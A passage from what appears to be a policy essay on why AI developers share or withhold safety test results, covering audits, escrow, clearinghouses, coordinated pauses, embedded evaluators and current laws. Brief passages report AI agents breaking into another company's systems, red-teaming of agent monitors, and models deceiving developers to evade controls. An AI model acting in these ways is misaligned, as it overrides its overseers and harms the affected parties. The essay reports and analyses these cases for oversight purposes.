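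The main finding about secrecy applies to test results as well, since a developer that breaks a sharing agreement profits until someone notices. Sharing is probably harder to sustain, because a withheld result may never come out, whereas *Cooperating against Catastrophe* assumes that a hidden model always becomes public after a fixed delay.

The temptation to wait and verify also applies to AI developers. A developer can't take back a report, so it would rather see its rival's before sending its own. Quick confirmation that a report has arrived could make both developers want to report second.

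The levels of risk at which restraint becomes possible don't carry over to sharing test results, because a warning can do good even if the rival does nothing in return, unlike a slowdown by one firm. The punishments also differ, since racing in response to a breach adds to the danger directly, while ending sharing only withdraws help.

### Sharing only with those who share

Developers can also make their promises conditional on each other's. Fudenberg and Koh recount that at the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, said he thought he would support a pause if all his competitors joined. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he would prefer that too, but that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get.

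A rule about who receives test results can help enforce an agreement to share them. Suppose developers benefit only from receiving each other's results. Each loses 1 by sharing its own result and gains 2 by receiving the other's, which gives the same prisoner's dilemma as before. The table shows how one developer's payoffs change if only contributors receive results, and if an escrow agent holds the results and releases them only when both developers have deposited theirs.

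| What happens | No conditions | Only contributors receive results | Escrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both share | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The developer alone shares | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| The developer alone withholds | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Neither shares | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under the contributors-only rule, a developer can no longer benefit from its rival's result while keeping its own secret. The game becomes a stag hunt, in which a developer does better by sharing if its rival is more than 50% likely to share. A developer that shares alone still loses 1, perhaps because it has revealed a flaw to the organisation that runs the exchange.

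Escrow removes that loss as well, as long as the agent keeps the deposit confidential. Sharing is then never worse than withholding, and it is better whenever the other developer shares. If a developer loses 0.1 by preparing a deposit when the other makes none, it needs to be only 9% confident that the other will make one. Escrow also removes the reason to wait and verify, because neither developer sees the other's results until both have committed.

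These rules look less attractive if a developer also benefits from making its rival's model safer. In the original sharing game, sharing reduced a developer's payoff by 3, and each report added 2 to both developers' payoffs, including the sender's. If a rival that contributes nothing can't see the report, a developer that shares alone loses 3, so it has to be 75% confident that the other will share for sharing to be worthwhile. Escrow still protects it from that loss, but the rival doesn't receive a useful warning if it deposits nothing. A developer that has found a severe danger may do better to send the warning unconditionally.

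Defining a contribution is also hard. If a report of "nothing found" qualifies, a developer can withhold its result and still receive the other's. If it doesn't, the rule excludes an honest developer whose tests found nothing. The agreement could instead require both developers to deposit complete records from a fixed set of tests.

A cryptographic commitment would help show that nobody had altered those records. *Computational Extensive-Form Games* (2015) describes such a scheme for a single binary digit, and the same idea extends to longer records. The sender first gives the receiver a string that fixes the digit without revealing it, and later reveals the digit and proves that it is the original one. A developer could commit to its records on the day of the test and reveal them when its rival did the same. This would prove that the records hadn't changed since the day of the test, but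 not that they were accurate or complete.

An intermediary can also encourage honesty by varying how much it tells each developer according to what that developer reports. Goltsman and Pavlov give an example with two firms that compete on quantity and have either high or low costs. If the firms talk directly, a high-cost firm will claim low costs so that its rival produces less, so neither believes the other. In the alternative, they report privately to a mediator, who makes an announcement only if both report high costs. A high-cost firm that lies can still make its rival produce less, but it gives up the chance to learn how much its rival will produce.

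That information is useful to a high-cost firm, which adjusts its output to its rival's, but not to a low-cost firm, which produces as much as it can regardless. In an example where capacity is 0.9 units, both types report honestly when each firm is at least 63% likely to have low costs. An exchange for AI developers might similarly tell a developer whether others had found a certain fault only if it reported the fault itself. A developer with the fault would want to know this more than one without it, so honest reporting might be in both developers' interest even if nobody checked the reports.

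### Disclosure that depends on the other side's promise

A developer may be willing to reveal a result but fear what its rival will do with it. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2022) illustrates this problem with two countries on the brink of war. One country could avoid war by letting inspectors see how strong its army is, but the inspectors would also discover its weak point. The other country could then attack that point, so the first refuses the inspection, and they may fight a war both would prefer to avoid.

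The proposed solution is to reveal the information only to a side that has already committed not to misuse it. Each player in the model submits a device, such as a computer program, that can examine the other's device before deciding what to reveal and how to act. The country with the strong army could use a program that allows the inspection only if the other side's program commits that side to accepting a fair division of the territory and not attacking.

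DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that such devices can support any achievable outcome, including any efficient one, that gives each player at least as much as it could secure while the others punished it and withheld their information. The players need to interact only once. In a simple version for the prisoner's dilemma, a program cooperates only if the other program's code is identical to its own. It would therefore not cooperate with a cooperative program whose code differed slightly, so DiGiovanni and Clifton construct programs that respond to what the other program would do.

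Companies can't read each other's intentions the way these programs read code. DiGiovanni and Clifton present their result as an upper limit on cooperation, beyond what current systems can do. A contract could copy part of the idea. For example, a developer might let a rival inspect an unreleased model only after the rival agreed not to use what it learned about training methods or launch dates. The agreement would have to be enforceable, because the rival couldn't forget what it had seen.

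### Safety frameworks that depend on rivals

OpenAI and Anthropic have published safety frameworks with promises that depend on what competitors do. These promises concern safeguards and pauses rather than sharing test results, but they raise similar problems.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lets the company reduce its required safeguards if another developer releases a highly capable model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the reduction wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the reduction and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

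Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had a similar clause in 2025. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, and the news outlet Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause development if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

If two developers adopted OpenAI's clause and kept to it, neither could be the first to weaken its safeguards, because each would need the other to release an unprotected model first. A promise that depends on having a lead may not bind either developer, even when neither has done anything wrong. For example, if each promised to pause only when it was six months ahead, and they were two months apart, neither would pause.

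Both kinds of clause also affect what developers want to tell each other. If a developer admits that its safeguards have failed, it may give rivals grounds to weaken theirs and compete harder. If it reveals that it is close behind the leader, it may release the leader from a promise to pause. A developer that wants its rivals to stay careful could therefore have a reason to keep both facts to itself.

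## Reporting rules, clearinghouses and outside evaluators

Two developers that promise to share test results have trouble enforcing the promise when neither can see what the other has found. A government can fine developers that withhold results, protect those that report them, and choose who receives the reports. An outside evaluator can look for results that a developer has kept to itself.

### Fines and safe harbours

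In the prisoner's dilemma version of the sharing game, where a developer loses 3 and gains 2 by sharing a report, it does better to share if the expected fine for withholding is above 1. If a regulator audits one developer in five and always finds withheld results, the fine has to exceed 5. If audits find only half of the withheld results, the fine has to exceed 10.

A safe harbour is a rule that protects a developer from some legal consequences of reporting, which lowers the cost of sharing. Suppose that legal risk makes up 1.5 of the cost of 3. A safe harbour that removes this risk cuts the cost to 1.5, and the developer then does better by sharing even without audits or fines. If the safe harbour cuts the cost only to 2.5, a fine is still needed, but at a 20% audit rate it has to exceed only 2.5.

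If reporting a flaw frees a developer from all liability, the developer has less reason to fix it. A narrower protection would stop regulators from using the report itself as evidence but leave the developer liable for any harm its model causes.

### Audits that cannot tell concealment from ignorance

Computer security is a close parallel, because companies have long had to decide whether to report break-ins. Laube and Böhme (2015), in *The Economics of Mandatory Security Breach Reporting to Authorities*, model two firms whose systems are connected, so that an attack on one can spread to the other. Each firm decides how much to spend on security and whether to report the breaches it detects (80% of them in the main examples) to an authority that uses the reports to advise other firms.

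Reporting costs a firm q in paperwork and lost reputation. If it conceals a breach, the regulator audits it with probability a, and an audited firm pays q anyway plus a fine S. It therefore reports if q is no more than a(q + S), or

a ≥ q/(q + S).

With a reporting cost of 0.2 and a fine of 1, the regulator has to audit about 17% of firms. The same logic slightly lowers the fine needed in the sharing game. If an audit makes a developer disclose a withheld result while it is still useful to the rival, the developer suffers the net loss of 1 that it was trying to avoid. At a 20% audit rate, the fine then has to exceed 4 instead of 5.

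Laube and Böhme set the fine at a level they assume the regulator can collect, which rules out the theoretical option of auditing almost nobody and threatening an enormous fine. A similar limit applies to small AI developers, which can pay only what they have.

The greater difficulty is that an audit in this model reveals a breach but not whether the firm knew about it, so a firm that missed the breach pays the same fine as one that hid it. Laube and Böhme find that enforcement lowers total costs when breaches spread easily, reporting costs little, the authority makes good use of reports and firms detect most of their own breaches. Otherwise, audits can leave firms worse off than no enforcement. The model somewhat understates the value of audits because it counts fines as a cost to society, although the state keeps the money.

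AI safety tests meet the first condition fairly well, since many jailbreaks work on several companies' models. They probably meet the last one poorly, because red teams miss many flaws. An auditor who finds an unreported flaw therefore learns little about whether the developer concealed it.

Compulsory disclosure can discourage testing, but fining developers for flaws they missed would offset this by giving them a reason to look. The fines might also lead them to test too much. In a companion paper, *Mandatory Security Information Sharing with Authorities* (2015), Laube and Böhme find that firms under such a rule spend too much on detecting breaches and too little on preventing them, though the way regulators enforce the rule can shift the balance back. Similarly, an AI developer might pay for more red-teaming when it would do better to train a safer model.

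### When sharing replaces a firm's own work

*Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* (Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn, 2003) shows that two firms each spend less on security when they share information. Whether they end up more or less secure depends on how well one firm's spending substitutes for the other's.

Suppose two AI developers each want the protection that 10 units of testing would give, and each unit of testing one developer shares protects the other as much as half a unit of its own. If they don't share results, each pays for 10 units. If both share, each needs to pay for only 6.7, because its rival's results provide as much protection as the other 3.3. Sharing therefore cuts each developer's spending on testing by a third without making either less safe.

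If one developer stops sharing but still receives its rival's results, the rival has to go back to 10 units. Half of those benefit the first developer, so it now pays for only 5. Gordon and colleagues worry about this temptation and conclude that a duty to share is unlikely to deliver its potential gains unless firms also have an incentive to comply.

The reduction in testing is harmless if the two red teams would have found the same flaws. If they would have found different ones, some flaws stay hidden from everyone. A regulator that counted only shared reports would miss this loss.

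Gordon and colleagues leave out direct rivalry by assuming that a firm's profits don't depend on whether the other firm suffers a breach. They acknowledge that a firm that gained customers from its rival's breach would have a reason not to help prevent it. Gal-Or and Ghose (2005), in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information*, consider customer demand instead. According to Laube and Böhme's summary, sharing can increase demand for the firms' products, and sharing and security spending can then reinforce each other.

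The two papers describe different reasons to invest. A developer that tests only to reach a fixed level of safety will invest less when a rival's results help it reach that level. If the developer tests to win customers, it may invest more, provided that shared results make the industry's products easier to trust and each improvement brings in more sales. This second outcome requires customers to notice and value the improvement, which is doubtful when the danger falls mainly on other people.

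### What happened when aviation protected reporters

In December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain on its approach to Dulles Airport near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly missed the same mountain after a similar misunderstanding about when it was safe to descend. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach the TWA crew.

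The US Federal Aviation Administration started a reporting programme in 1975 and offered some immunity to people who used it. Pilots had reason to distrust the programme, because the agency could suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA, which has no such power, began collecting the reports and removing the names. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation to NASA within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension. The protection does not cover crimes or accidents.

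Denmark offers a rough measure of how much such protection can increase reporting. A 2001 law required air traffic controllers to report incidents, protected those who did and penalised those who didn't. Reports rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year. Because the law combined protection with a penalty, we can't tell which mattered more. The increase also doesn't prove that flying became safer, although incidents have to be reported before others can learn from them.

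In Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026), OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, cites the airline industry as a precedent for competitors helping each other on safety. But a developer that reports a dangerous capability may reveal how far ahead it is, a commercial risk that a pilot reporting a confusing chart doesn't face. Immunity removes the fear of punishment but not this risk.

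### A clearinghouse for dangerous capabilities

*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) proposes a national coordinator, preferably inside the US government, to receive reports of dangerous AI capabilities from developers, contracted evaluators and independent researchers. "Dual-use" here means useful for both attack and defence. The coordinator would pass serious reports to those who can act on them, such as health and cybersecurity agencies, other AI companies, and firms that make DNA to order.

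A report would trigger an investigation and countermeasures but no automatic pause. In one hypothetical case, a developer discovers during training that its model can find and exploit weaknesses in critical infrastructure. It tells the coordinator, and government agencies then use the model to find and repair the weaknesses. A year later, a hostile state builds a similar model and achieves little with it.

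O'Brien and colleagues estimate that the office would initially cost about $8 million a year and handle between 100 and 1,000 reports, most of them from five to ten companies. They also point to US cybersecurity legislation, which gives operators of critical infrastructure 72 hours to report a serious incident.

Companies might not report voluntarily for several reasons. Trade secrets could leak from a badly secured agency, and a bad result could damage a company's reputation. Some tests also carry legal risks. A model might work out classified nuclear information, and confirming that it can design an illegal drug might involve making the drug. The coordinator would therefore arrange protection against regulatory liability and the loss of trade secrets.

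In the sharing game, a developer's incentive to report depends heavily on whether rivals receive the warning. Suppose half of the sender's loss of 3 comes from helping a competitor. A clearinghouse that told only government agencies would cut the loss to 1.5. But the rival's model would stay unrepaired, so the sender's own benefit might fall from 2 to 1, and reporting would still leave it worse off. If the clearinghouse instead told rivals about the flaw and the repair without revealing the sender's name or plans, the loss might be 1.5 and the benefit still 2, so the sender would gain by reporting.

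A developer could gain by running weak tests or deciding that a result falls just short of the reporting threshold. O'Brien and colleagues interviewed experts who complained that definitions of dangerous capabilities were too vague. Vague definitions could also lead companies to protect themselves by reporting everything, which would make the important warnings harder to find.

As in aviation, the choice of host may affect how willing companies are to report. One candidate was the US AI Safety Institute, and O'Brien and colleagues noted that companies might worry less about reporting to it because its parent agency is not a regulator. Their proposal was meant to strengthen reporting duties under a 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

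### Pausing after a failed test

*Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) proposes a scheme in which a report could have much larger consequences. When a model fails a test for sufficiently dangerous capabilities, its developer stops training and deploying it. Other developers then pause work on similar models, and nobody resumes until the models meet agreed safety thresholds.

They describe four versions, which differ in who hears about the failure and who can enforce the pause.

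| Version | How other developers learn of the failure | What makes them pause |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | The developer publishes it | Public pressure |
| Agreement | The developer tells them | A contract with penalties |
| Shared auditor | The auditor tells them | Each developer's contract with the auditor |
| Legal duty | A regulator tells them | The law |

A developer that pauses after failing a safety test loses less if its rivals pause too. Suppose it has a 70% chance of winning contracts worth 100, and pausing alone would cut that chance to 50%, an expected loss of 20. If its rivals also pause, its chance stays at 70% and it loses only the cost of the delay, say 4. A joint pause therefore reduces the loss from reporting honestly, but a developer that can hide the failure still saves 4 by doing so.

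A shared auditor largely removes this choice because it runs the tests and notifies the other developers itself. Alaga and Schuett consider this version particularly promising, and think developers should eventually be legally required to test and pause. They acknowledge that no empirical evidence yet supports the scheme's expected benefits.

Developers could still game the system by training a model to pass the tests or by submitting a different version from the one they later release. A leader might fake a failure to hold back its competitors, and a laggard might fake one to cause a pause and catch up. If a pause would raise the laggard's chance of winning from 30% to 40%, a false alarm is worth 10% of what winning is worth to it.

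Some developers might break the rules and pay the penalty. If secretly training through the pause raises a developer's chance of winning from 70% to 85%, its expected payoff rises by 15, so a contractual fine of 10 would not stop it even if it were certain to be caught. Alaga and Schuett suggest tying penalties to revenue. They also suggest whistleblower programmes, since faking a failure or ignoring a pause would probably require several teams to cooperate.

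### Evaluators inside the company

An auditor who can only query a finished model is unlikely to discover what its developer already knows about it. In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) recommend giving independent evaluators roughly the same access as an employee, usually in the developer's own offices. The evaluators could examine internal systems, interview staff and read test results and incident reports.

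This access addresses the weakness in Laube and Böhme's audits, because an evaluator who finds both a flaw and an earlier internal report about it can tell concealment from ignorance. Access could also make smaller fines sufficient by raising the chance of detection. In the prisoner's dilemma, raising that chance from 20% to 80% lowers the necessary fine from just over 5 to just over 1.25.

METR carried out the first such assessment in March 2026. One staff member spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its agents had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. The investigators could not query the model involved, and they had so much material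 to review that they had to give much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

These visits show that developers will admit outsiders for a limited purpose, but they are weaker evidence that a developer would tolerate an evaluator who stayed and kept finding embarrassing results. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have since committed to hosting embedded evaluators, in Anthropic's case on an ongoing basis.

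Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to publish detailed reports at least every quarter. The developer could remove sensitive information, but the evaluator would keep editorial control and say whether the deletions affected its conclusions. Findings would first go to a senior employee responsible for safety. Serious or unresolved concerns would go to the board or another oversight body, and eventually to a government agency if those bodies failed to act.

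This process does not force the developer to stop a release, and a developer could benefit from hosting evaluators while limiting what they learn. It might restrict their access on security grounds, choose when they visit or keep awkward discussions out of written records. Charnock and colleagues recommend that developers give a reason whenever they refuse a request, and list unannounced assessments as one option. Some restrictions are legitimate because evaluators may come across trade secrets by accident, which makes it harder to recognise when a developer's reason is only an excuse.

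### How to pay the people who check

Evaluators respond to incentives too. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models a market in which AI companies must hire private regulators, and the government pays those regulators to catch unsafe development. A regulator can spend 1 on good tools and catch an unsafe company 60% of the time, or spend nothing and catch none. Companies see the regulator's choice before deciding how safely to work.

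The obvious scheme is to pay the regulator a bounty for each unsafe company it catches. The alternative, which Bova and colleagues call a "vigilant incentive", is to pay the regulator by default but take the money back if it misses unsafe behaviour. With a payment of 1.2, the regulator's profit per company is as follows.

| What companies do | Bounty, good tools | Bounty, no tools | Vigilant, good tools | Vigilant, no tools |
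|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work safely only if the regulator has good tools | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Always work safely | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Never work safely | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |

The first row shows why the bounty fails. When the regulator has good tools, companies behave for fear of being caught, so the regulator catches nobody and never recovers what it spent. It then stops spending, and the companies cut corners again. With the vigilant incentive, the regulator earns 0.2 when it deters companies from cutting corners.

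Under the scheme, a regulator can still save money by letting its tools go out of date if companies work safely whatever it does, as the second row shows. In Bova and colleagues' simulations, this sometimes allows unsafe work to return. A higher payment would make more regulators invest, but would also lead them to slow down companies whose work carries little risk.

The model concerns unsafe development, but the lesson also seems to apply to withheld test results. An evaluator paid for each concealed result it found would lose money when evaluating a developer that concealed nothing. A fixed fee that the evaluator had to return if a concealed result later came out would reward it for deterring concealment. Somebody else would then have to look for results the evaluator missed, because the evaluator would lose its fee by admitting its own mistake.

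### What the rules require now

Current laws mostly require developers to explain their testing and report serious incidents. They leave developers considerable freedom over which tests to run.

| Rule | Testing | Reports to government or auditors | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, for the most capable general-purpose models | Evaluate the model, including by simulated attack | Serious incidents, to the EU's AI Office | No general duty to publish safety test results |
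| EU code of practice, a voluntary way to comply with the Act | Generally includes independent external evaluators | A detailed safety report on each model, to the AI Office | Summaries where necessary |
| California's SB 53, for large developers | Follow the developer's own published framework | Critical safety incidents, and summaries of catastrophic risks from internal use, to the state's emergency office | The framework, and a summary of risk assessments and their results at release |
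| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Follow a published safety framework | Safety incidents, to the state within 72 hours | The framework |
| Illinois' SB 315 | Describe how outside parties assess catastrophic risks | An annual independent audit of compliance | The framework |

None of these rules generally requires a developer to warn a rival before release. California's law makes results public when the model comes out, which helps customers more than a competitor about to launch a model with the same fault. Incident reports under the law can come sooner, normally within 15 days of discovery, but a bad test result is often not an incident. For example, a model deceiving its developer to get around its controls can count as a critical safety incident if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe, but not if the deception occurs during a test designed to provoke it. The most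 useful early warnings may therefore fall outside the duty to report.

The fines also vary greatly. SB 53 allows up to $1 million per violation. If the state detected one violation in five, the largest expected fine would be $200,000, which is trivial compared with the value of a major release. The EU can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, the maximum fine would be $600 million, and the largest expected fine would be $120 million at the same detection rate. In California, damage to a company's reputation could matter more than the fine, but only if the violation becomes public.

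The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six technology companies signed in September 2026, adds no legal penalty. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee (*Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*, 2026). An auditor could raise the chance that someone finds a withheld result. Whether this changes a developer's incentives depends on what the auditor is allowed to see and whom it is allowed to tell.

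### When sharing becomes collusion

Competition law complicates every arrangement in which rivals talk to each other. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans anticompetitive agreements between companies, and Section 1 of the Sherman Act does much the same in the United States. Alaga and Schuett, who stress that they are not antitrust experts, think a joint commitment to pause could break these laws.

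The developer of the faulty coding agent could tell its rival several things, which carry different risks.

| What the developer tells its rival | Why it might restrict competition |
|---|---|
| How to test for the fault and repair it | It probably doesn't, since each company still decides for itself what to release |
| That it has postponed its own launch by three months | The rival can relax, keep its prices up and launch later too |
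| That it will delay its launch if the rival does | The two would be agreeing to withhold products from customers |

A safety motive may not protect the third arrangement from antitrust law. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned its members from bidding against each other on price. The society argued that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings, but the court refused to accept that competition itself was dangerous. A developer that defended a joint delay by saying that racing is unsafe would be making a similar argument.

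Alaga and Schuett suggest that developers independently make their commitments to pause, leave commercially sensitive details out of warnings, and communicate through an auditor or regulator. An intermediary helps only if it filters what it passes on. If it told each company when the others planned to launch, they could coordinate through it.

Claims Journal reports that OpenAI sees no need for an antitrust waiver to work on safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind, but Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff have proposed a narrow exemption for sharing information about cyber and biological threats, loss of control over AI systems, and Chinese companies' attempts to extract data. In September 2026 a person familiar with the bill said it had become part of the annual defence bill, but Congress seemed unlikely to pass any AI proposal before the end of the year.

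Legal uncertainty can deter sharing even when it is lawful. A 5% chance of a lawsuit that would cost a developer 24 adds 1.2 to its cost of sharing. If the cost of 3 in the prisoner's dilemma includes this 1.2, an exemption would cut the cost to 1.8, and each developer would gain by sending its report. An exemption that also covered release dates could make sharing even more attractive, because the developers could then use a safety warning to agree on a profitable delay.

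## What developers have disclosed in practice

Companies have shared safety information with each other several times since 2025, but the best-documented exchanges concern AI models already on sale. Developers in the sharing game choose whether to share before release, so these exchanges are only indirect evidence about that choice. They still show what kinds of information companies will give a rival and what kinds they withhold.

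### Warnings about copied models

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the Frontier Model Forum's information-sharing agreement in March 2025. According to *On closed-door AI safety research*, an online essay that draws partly on conversations with company staff, they promised to share information about threats, vulnerabilities and capability advances. Their list of worrying capabilities includes "model autonomy" (roughly, a model's ability to act without supervision). The public terms don't appear to cover fixes for safety problems, such as a training method that makes a model easier to control, and they don't make clear how binding the promise is.

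In the coding-agent example, a developer gained by sending its rival a repair but lost by revealing its launch plans. By that reasoning, the agreement omits repairs and calls for information that is more damaging to share, because news of a capability advance shows rivals who is ahead. The reason may be that members consider warnings urgent but think repairs can wait for an ordinary research paper. The public terms give outsiders no way to check whether a member has ever used the agreement to report a finding about an unreleased model.

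The best-known exchange through the Forum is about the copying of models. In April 2026, Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* reported that the three companies were helping each other detect "adversarial distillation", which means training a cheap model on a stronger model's answers against the owner's terms. OpenAI confirmed that it took part. Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment, so most of the details come from unnamed people.

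The sharing game predicts this exchange. Suppose a developer loses 1 by admitting that somebody has copied its model, and stopping the copier is worth 4 to each of the three companies. The developer then gains 3 by reporting, even if it never hears anything in return. The exchange harms the copier, which isn't a member, whereas a rival that receives a safety test result may use it to overtake the sender. A receiver can also check a report of copying fairly easily by looking for the same pattern of requests in its own records.

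Safety and politics could also be part of the motive. A copied model may lack the original's safeguards, and when OpenAI confirmed the effort, it pointed to a memo it had sent to Congress accusing the Chinese company DeepSeek of free-riding on American models. The three companies hadn't yet shown how much Chinese developers' progress depended on copying.

Even in this exchange, doubts about antitrust law limited what the companies shared, people familiar with the matter told Hindustan Times. Those doubts may be stronger here than for safety tests, because the companies are acting together against competitors. Still, the exchange shows that members can share sensitive information through the Forum when they have a common interest, though not that a member would use it to report a flaw in its own next model.

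### Testing a rival's released models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's publicly available models and published their findings on the same day in August. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI, Anthropic Team Up For Research On Hallucinations, Jailbreaking* reports that the companies looked for made-up facts and for behaviour that a model's developers didn't intend. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, while Anthropic tested models including GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, according to Crouse (2025), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Stress-Tested Each Other’s AI*. Anthropic also checked whether OpenAI's models flattered users, tried to preserve themselves or helped with misuse. Each company found flaws in the other's models, according to Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems*.

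This arrangement avoids several problems that weaken a developer's own reports. A developer couldn't run 20 tests on its own model and publish only the best results, because its rival chose the tests. Neither company had to expose its flaws alone, because both sets of findings came out together. A rival might exaggerate the flaws it found, but the model's owner could rerun the tests and object. Other people could check the findings only in part because, as Dataconomy notes, each company gave the other access to versions with reduced safeguards, which ordinary customers don't have.

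*Horizontal Product Differentiation* suggests that this kind of disclosure should do companies little harm. Rivals can already test a model that is on sale, so a developer that invites them to do so gives up little secrecy. But a desire for publicity would explain the exercise equally well, and one exercise isn't enough to tell which explanation is right. The exercise let both companies present themselves as responsible, and OpenAI called it the "first major cross-lab exercise in safety and alignment testing".

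OpenAI left GPT-5 out of the exercise because it hadn't yet released the model. GPT-5 came out in August, the same month the companies published their findings. The flaws Anthropic found were in models already in use, but a warning about GPT-5 could have reached OpenAI before customers began using it.

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic considered a binding agreement to test each other's models. The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* revealed the talks on 21 September. The agreement would have let each company query the other's commercial models, and neither would have kept the other's data. The draft excluded unreleased models, according to the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 (*报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*).

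Most likely, OpenAI and Anthropic have no agreement in force to test each other's models, and nobody outside the companies knows why. The South Korean broadcaster SBS's *오픈AI-앤트로픽, '서로 AI 모델 검증' 협약 추진* reports that lawyers for the two companies were working on the final terms earlier in the year. A person who knew about the talks couldn't say whether the companies had concluded a deal before July, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Both companies declined to comment. Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, quotes coverage that the companies abandoned the deal "for unknown reasons", but this is second-hand. Mint described the negotiations as still under way, as did Rai (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow*, but that now looks wrong.

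One possible obstacle is that a tester can put thousands of questions to its rival's model and use the answers to copy it. The promise not to keep data was presumably meant to prevent this, but a company can't easily check whether its rival has deleted the data.

Another is liability. Elon Musk, who runs the rival developer xAI, said that a company would face "enormous" liability if it released a model after a competitor had raised the alarm. This could discourage cross-testing if courts make developers pay only for faults they knew about. In the earlier example of that rule, a rival's test would lead the developer to repair any fault, at an average cost of 1. The test would reduce expected harm to others by 20, but the developer would still prefer not to know the result unless it got something in return.

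Ehsan concludes that cross-testing probably can't stay voluntary, because a company that takes part collects written warnings that a company outside the arrangement avoids. A rule that applied to every company would remove this disadvantage. The argument is commentary, not evidence about why these talks ended.

Antitrust law could also have worried the lawyers. Dario Amodei of Anthropic had expressed concern that cooperation between leading companies might violate it. On 20 September, paying subscribers filed a class action over the public agreement between Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Musk that the industry should slow down. The lawsuit came too late to have affected the talks earlier in the year, but it may discourage another attempt.

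Both the 2025 exercise and the 2026 draft exclude unreleased models, which is the most informative fact about sharing before release. One possible reason, based on Emery-Xu and colleagues' race model, is that access to an unreleased model shows a rival how close the race is. A more practical reason is that an unreleased model may change every week, so a rival's findings could be out of date before the developer reads them.

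Musk proposed in September that competitors review each other's models before release. Altman has instead backed Amodei's plan to place independent evaluators inside each company. These evaluators could examine an unreleased model without giving a competitor the chance to copy it, which may be why Altman and Amodei, who head competing companies, both prefer them.

### The planned standards body

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have also been planning an organisation that would set common safety standards. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind published a proposal for one in July 2026. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reports that the three companies were discussing the idea before Amodei called for coordination on 12 September. OpenAI confirmed the work three days after his call. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working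 to create an AI standards body* (2026) says the organisation would be modelled on the self-regulatory body that oversees American brokers and investment firms.

According to Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026), the three companies first wanted federal oversight. The White House considered a public-private regulator and drafted an order, but the effort stalled after the heads of Meta and Nvidia objected. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves. By late September, they hoped to launch the group without government oversight at the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

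李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* gives the most detailed account of the proposed Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). SAFA would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting incidents, spell out how companies should keep their voluntary promises, and accredit auditors. Its planners hadn't decided whether it would test models itself, or how it would divide the work with the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which already does some testing.

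Unlike the cross-testing deal, this plan covers models before release. As with Alaga and Schuett's shared auditor, results could go to an intermediary instead of directly to a rival. But the reported functions don't include warning other members about a bad result. SAFA could make each company's testing more credible to customers and governments, but a competitor could still launch a model with the same fault.

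The companies may have proposed the plan because they are in a stag hunt, and a common standard would assure each that the others will disclose too. A less charitable explanation is that established companies gain from rules that keep competitors out. 李 reports that some people in the industry fear the plan could do this, particularly to developers of open models. Meta and many of those developers would probably not be included in the first round of assessments. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, rejects industry-wide coordination on safety standards and wants each company to be responsible for its own products.

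The three companies also differ in their public promises. In November 2026, six governments and ten AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, backed the "Paris call for AI safety and security". BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that the signatories agreed to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and risks, and to provide early warnings. Google and Meta hadn't signed, and it wasn't clear how anyone would enforce the commitments. A company risks little by making a promise without penalties, so a signature is weak evidence that it would disclose a damaging result. A refusal to sign is also hard to interpret, because a company might object to another part of the text.

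### What companies publish about their tests

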